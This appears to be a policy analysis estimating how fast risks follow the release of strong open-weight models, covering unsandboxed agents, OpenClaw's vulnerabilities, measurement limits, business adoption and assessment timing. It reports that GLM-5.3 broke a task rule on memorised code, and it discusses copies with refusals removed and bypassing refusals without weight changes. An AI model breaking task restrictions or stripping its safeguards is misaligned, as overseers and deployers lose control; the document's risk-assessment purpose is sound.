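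Suppose 1,000 deployers each give an agent 1,000 tasks a year, and one task in 100,000 leads to a command that would cause serious damage outside the project folder if nothing blocked it. There would be about one such accident every ten years if 1% of the deployers had no sandbox, and about three a year if 30% had none. The first unsandboxed run could happen on release day in both cases, so its date is almost useless for telling them apart.

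An agent's access can matter even more than the share of agents running without a sandbox. An agent with a hospital's administrator password could do more harm in one accident than 300 agents on spare laptops could in a year. Persuading the last few hobbyists to use a sandbox would therefore achieve less than keeping such passwords away from agents in hospitals, banks and power companies. Safer defaults in popular agent software would also help, because one change can protect thousands of people who would never have read a security guide.

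### What the deployment figures measure

OpenClaw, the local agent program that Unsloth's instructions connect to a compressed Kimi model, shows how fast agent software can spread. Pirch and colleagues report that it came out in November 2025 and had more than 360,000 stars on GitHub by May 2026, which made it the site's sixth most-starred project. Users can give it access to their files and to their email, calendar and other accounts. Some use it to control smart-home devices or trade shares.

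OpenClaw has a poor security record. By the time of the study, it had over 100 entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, five of them critical and 41 of high severity. The malware-scanning service VirusTotal had documented hundreds of malicious add-ons in February 2026. Online marketplaces offer more than a million add-ons. An add-on can bring other people's programs onto the user's machine, so even a careful user may run code that nobody has checked.

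The researchers concluded that running OpenClaw and similar agents securely takes detailed knowledge of the system and careful configuration, which is a lot to expect of casual users. But they didn't measure how people set up their own copies. Giving the project a star takes one click and doesn't mean that the person installed the program. A long list of vulnerabilities may partly reflect how many people were looking for them. The researchers also left out coding agents, reasoning that their makers control the environment more tightly.

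Internet scans count programs that can be reached from the internet, whether or not they run in a sandbox. A scanner contacts large numbers of addresses and records which ones respond like a known program, such as an inference server. An inference server that accepts requests from strangers has an access problem, but it only returns text, and the agent using it may be safely confined on another machine. An agent's control page that anyone can open is more worrying because the program behind it can run commands, though that program may still be inside a virtual machine. A scan in July 2026 would have counted the open sandboxes at Modal Labs as exposed, although their isolation held.

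Scans also miss the most common kind of private use, an agent on a laptop behind a home router. Such an agent doesn't respond to unsolicited connections from the internet, even if it can read all of its owner's files. Scans can overcount too, because a machine whose address changes may be counted twice and some apparent servers are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. The number of exposed servers could therefore be much higher or much lower than the number of unsandboxed agents.

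Surveys could better estimate the share that matters, but only with precise questions. Asking developers whether they approve an agent's actions doesn't measure whether the agent is isolated. An agent running freely in a virtual machine with no network connection and nothing valuable inside is usually safer than one on an unprotected laptop whose developer approves every command. A useful survey would ask where the agent's commands run, which passwords it can read and which network addresses it can contact. It would also need a random sample of developers, because people who answer a security company's questionnaire may be more careful than most.

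Harness makers could collect better data by having the harness report, with the user's consent, whether it is running in a container or virtual machine and whether outgoing connections are restricted. This wouldn't rely on users remembering their settings or require sending any prompts or files. The data would omit people who refused, who might be the least cautious, but it would show whether a safer default had changed what most users do.

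### Copies with the refusals removed

GLM-5.3's three fine-tuned copies appeared within nine days, but their number isn't evidence of what they were trained to do, which may have been something harmless, such as improving the model's French. The 37 compressed copies aren't evidence of deliberate tampering either, although compression can accidentally weaken refusals. The first copy known to have lost most of its refusals is one that Anthropic altered for its own tests and described 32 days after the weights were released.

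An attacker could have been much faster. Anthropic used 2,200 hours of GPU time, which is just under three days on 32 GPUs. Anyone who had already altered GLM-5.2, which has the same base model, could probably reuse some of that work. Someone who accepted a less thorough result might need even less time.

CBS News found more than 8,000 "abliterated" models on Hugging Face, which suggests that many people already know how to make them. The count includes many different models, and possibly several versions of the same one, but omits unlabeled copies and copies that people keep to themselves. It doesn't show the date of the first altered copy of GLM-5.3, but it makes a wait of several months seem unlikely.

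An attacker could get past GLM-5.3's refusals without changing the weights from the day the model was published. The date of the first public altered copy therefore also matters less, since such a copy mainly helps people who lack the skill to do this.

### How quickly businesses switch

Businesses have a strong financial reason to adopt open models. The payments company Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and Codex to Chinese open-weight models, and its coding costs fell by 90%, Cybernews reports. The software company SAP replaced some of the most expensive models in its products with cheaper open ones, including in an internal consulting assistant. In a Capgemini survey, nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more of these cheaper models over the next year.

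None of this shows how long adoption takes after a particular release. Cybernews doesn't give the date of Revolut's move or name the models. SAP's assistant might not run commands. The Capgemini figure measures intentions, and it counts an executive planning a second small trial the same as one planning to switch the whole company.

The reports don't cover isolation either. Revolut probably gave most of its 2,000 engineers the same agent set-up, so a decision by a few people could leave nearly all of the agents sandboxed, or nearly none. If each engineer had instead set up their own agent, with a 1% chance of leaving out the sandbox, about 20 would be running without one. A large company is therefore easier to secure than 2,000 hobbyists, because fewer people have to get it right, but one mistake there is more dangerous because it can affect nearly every agent.

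A company's first move to open models is probably slow, because it has to choose a hosting provider or buy hardware, check the contract and test the model on its own tasks. Replacing one open model with another later takes much less work, and price cuts encourage it. K3.1 Pro, for example, cost a third less than K3 through Moonshot's API, according to Metro Libre.

New models also arrive faster than many companies can review them. The weights of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 41, 32 and 68 days apart. A company that took two months to approve each model would usually be one release behind. For most office and coding work this delay matters little, since the older model is still useful and outsiders have had time to examine it.

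### When an independent assessment arrives

Artificial Analysis scored GLM-5.3's general ability ten days before the weights were released, but such a score is of little help in choosing a sandbox. The first cyber assessment, by CAISI, came 20 days after the release, when people had already downloaded the model hundreds of thousands of times.

Private testers can be quicker than government ones, as they were with GLM-5.2. Z.ai published the model's weights on 16 June. On 25 June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) cited security evaluations by two companies, Graphistry and Semgrep. CAISI completed its assessment on 8 July, 22 days after the release, but its parent agency, NIST (2026), didn't publish it until 17 July, 31 days after the release. The nine days in between may have allowed useful checks, but an early summary would have helped deployers.

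Kimi K3 was the exception, because hosted access let UK AISI and CAISI publish their results before the weights came out. Z.ai and Moonshot have since offered hosted access for at least ten days before each release. This allows early testing, but testers can't fully examine an altered copy until they have the weights.

Cyber assessments can show that a model writes exploits well and so needs a stronger sandbox, but a deployer such as a hospital also has to know whether the model follows restrictions during ordinary work. Help Net Security reports that after GLM-5.3 broke its rule on memorised code, Irregular advised organisations to test how reliably a model obeys task restrictions before giving it more access or autonomy. That advice appeared about two months after the weights came out, when some companies had probably already given their agents access.

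Deployers can reduce this problem by waiting. A company that tried GLM-5.3 only in a tightly restricted sandbox for the first five weeks after its release could have read CAISI's and Anthropic's findings before connecting the model to anything important. It would have lost little, because it could have kept using its previous model for sensitive work.

### Estimates for the next strong open model

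The estimates below are for a large open model that its developer first offers as a hosted service, as Z.ai and Moonshot did in 2026. Times are counted from when the developer publishes the weights. "Wide business use" means that several large companies have each moved hundreds of employees to the model.

| Event | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First unsandboxed agent using the hosted model | Before publication | Inferred from 10 to 14 days of earlier access and the ease of switching models in an existing harness |
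| First unsandboxed agent using a downloaded copy | Within a day, or a few days at most | Inferred from download numbers and from Hyperstack's next-day run of K3 |
| First public copy with most refusals removed | 3 days to 2 weeks | Inferred from the computing time Anthropic needed and GLM-5.3's first fine-tuned copies |
| Wide business use | 1 to 6 months | Inferred, with low confidence, because the adoption reports don't give dates |
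| First government cyber assessment | Between 4 days before and 31 days after | Measured for Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 |

A smaller model would probably reach the first three stages sooner, because more people can run and modify it on hardware they already own. The assessment could take longer, since government testers have focused on the strongest models.
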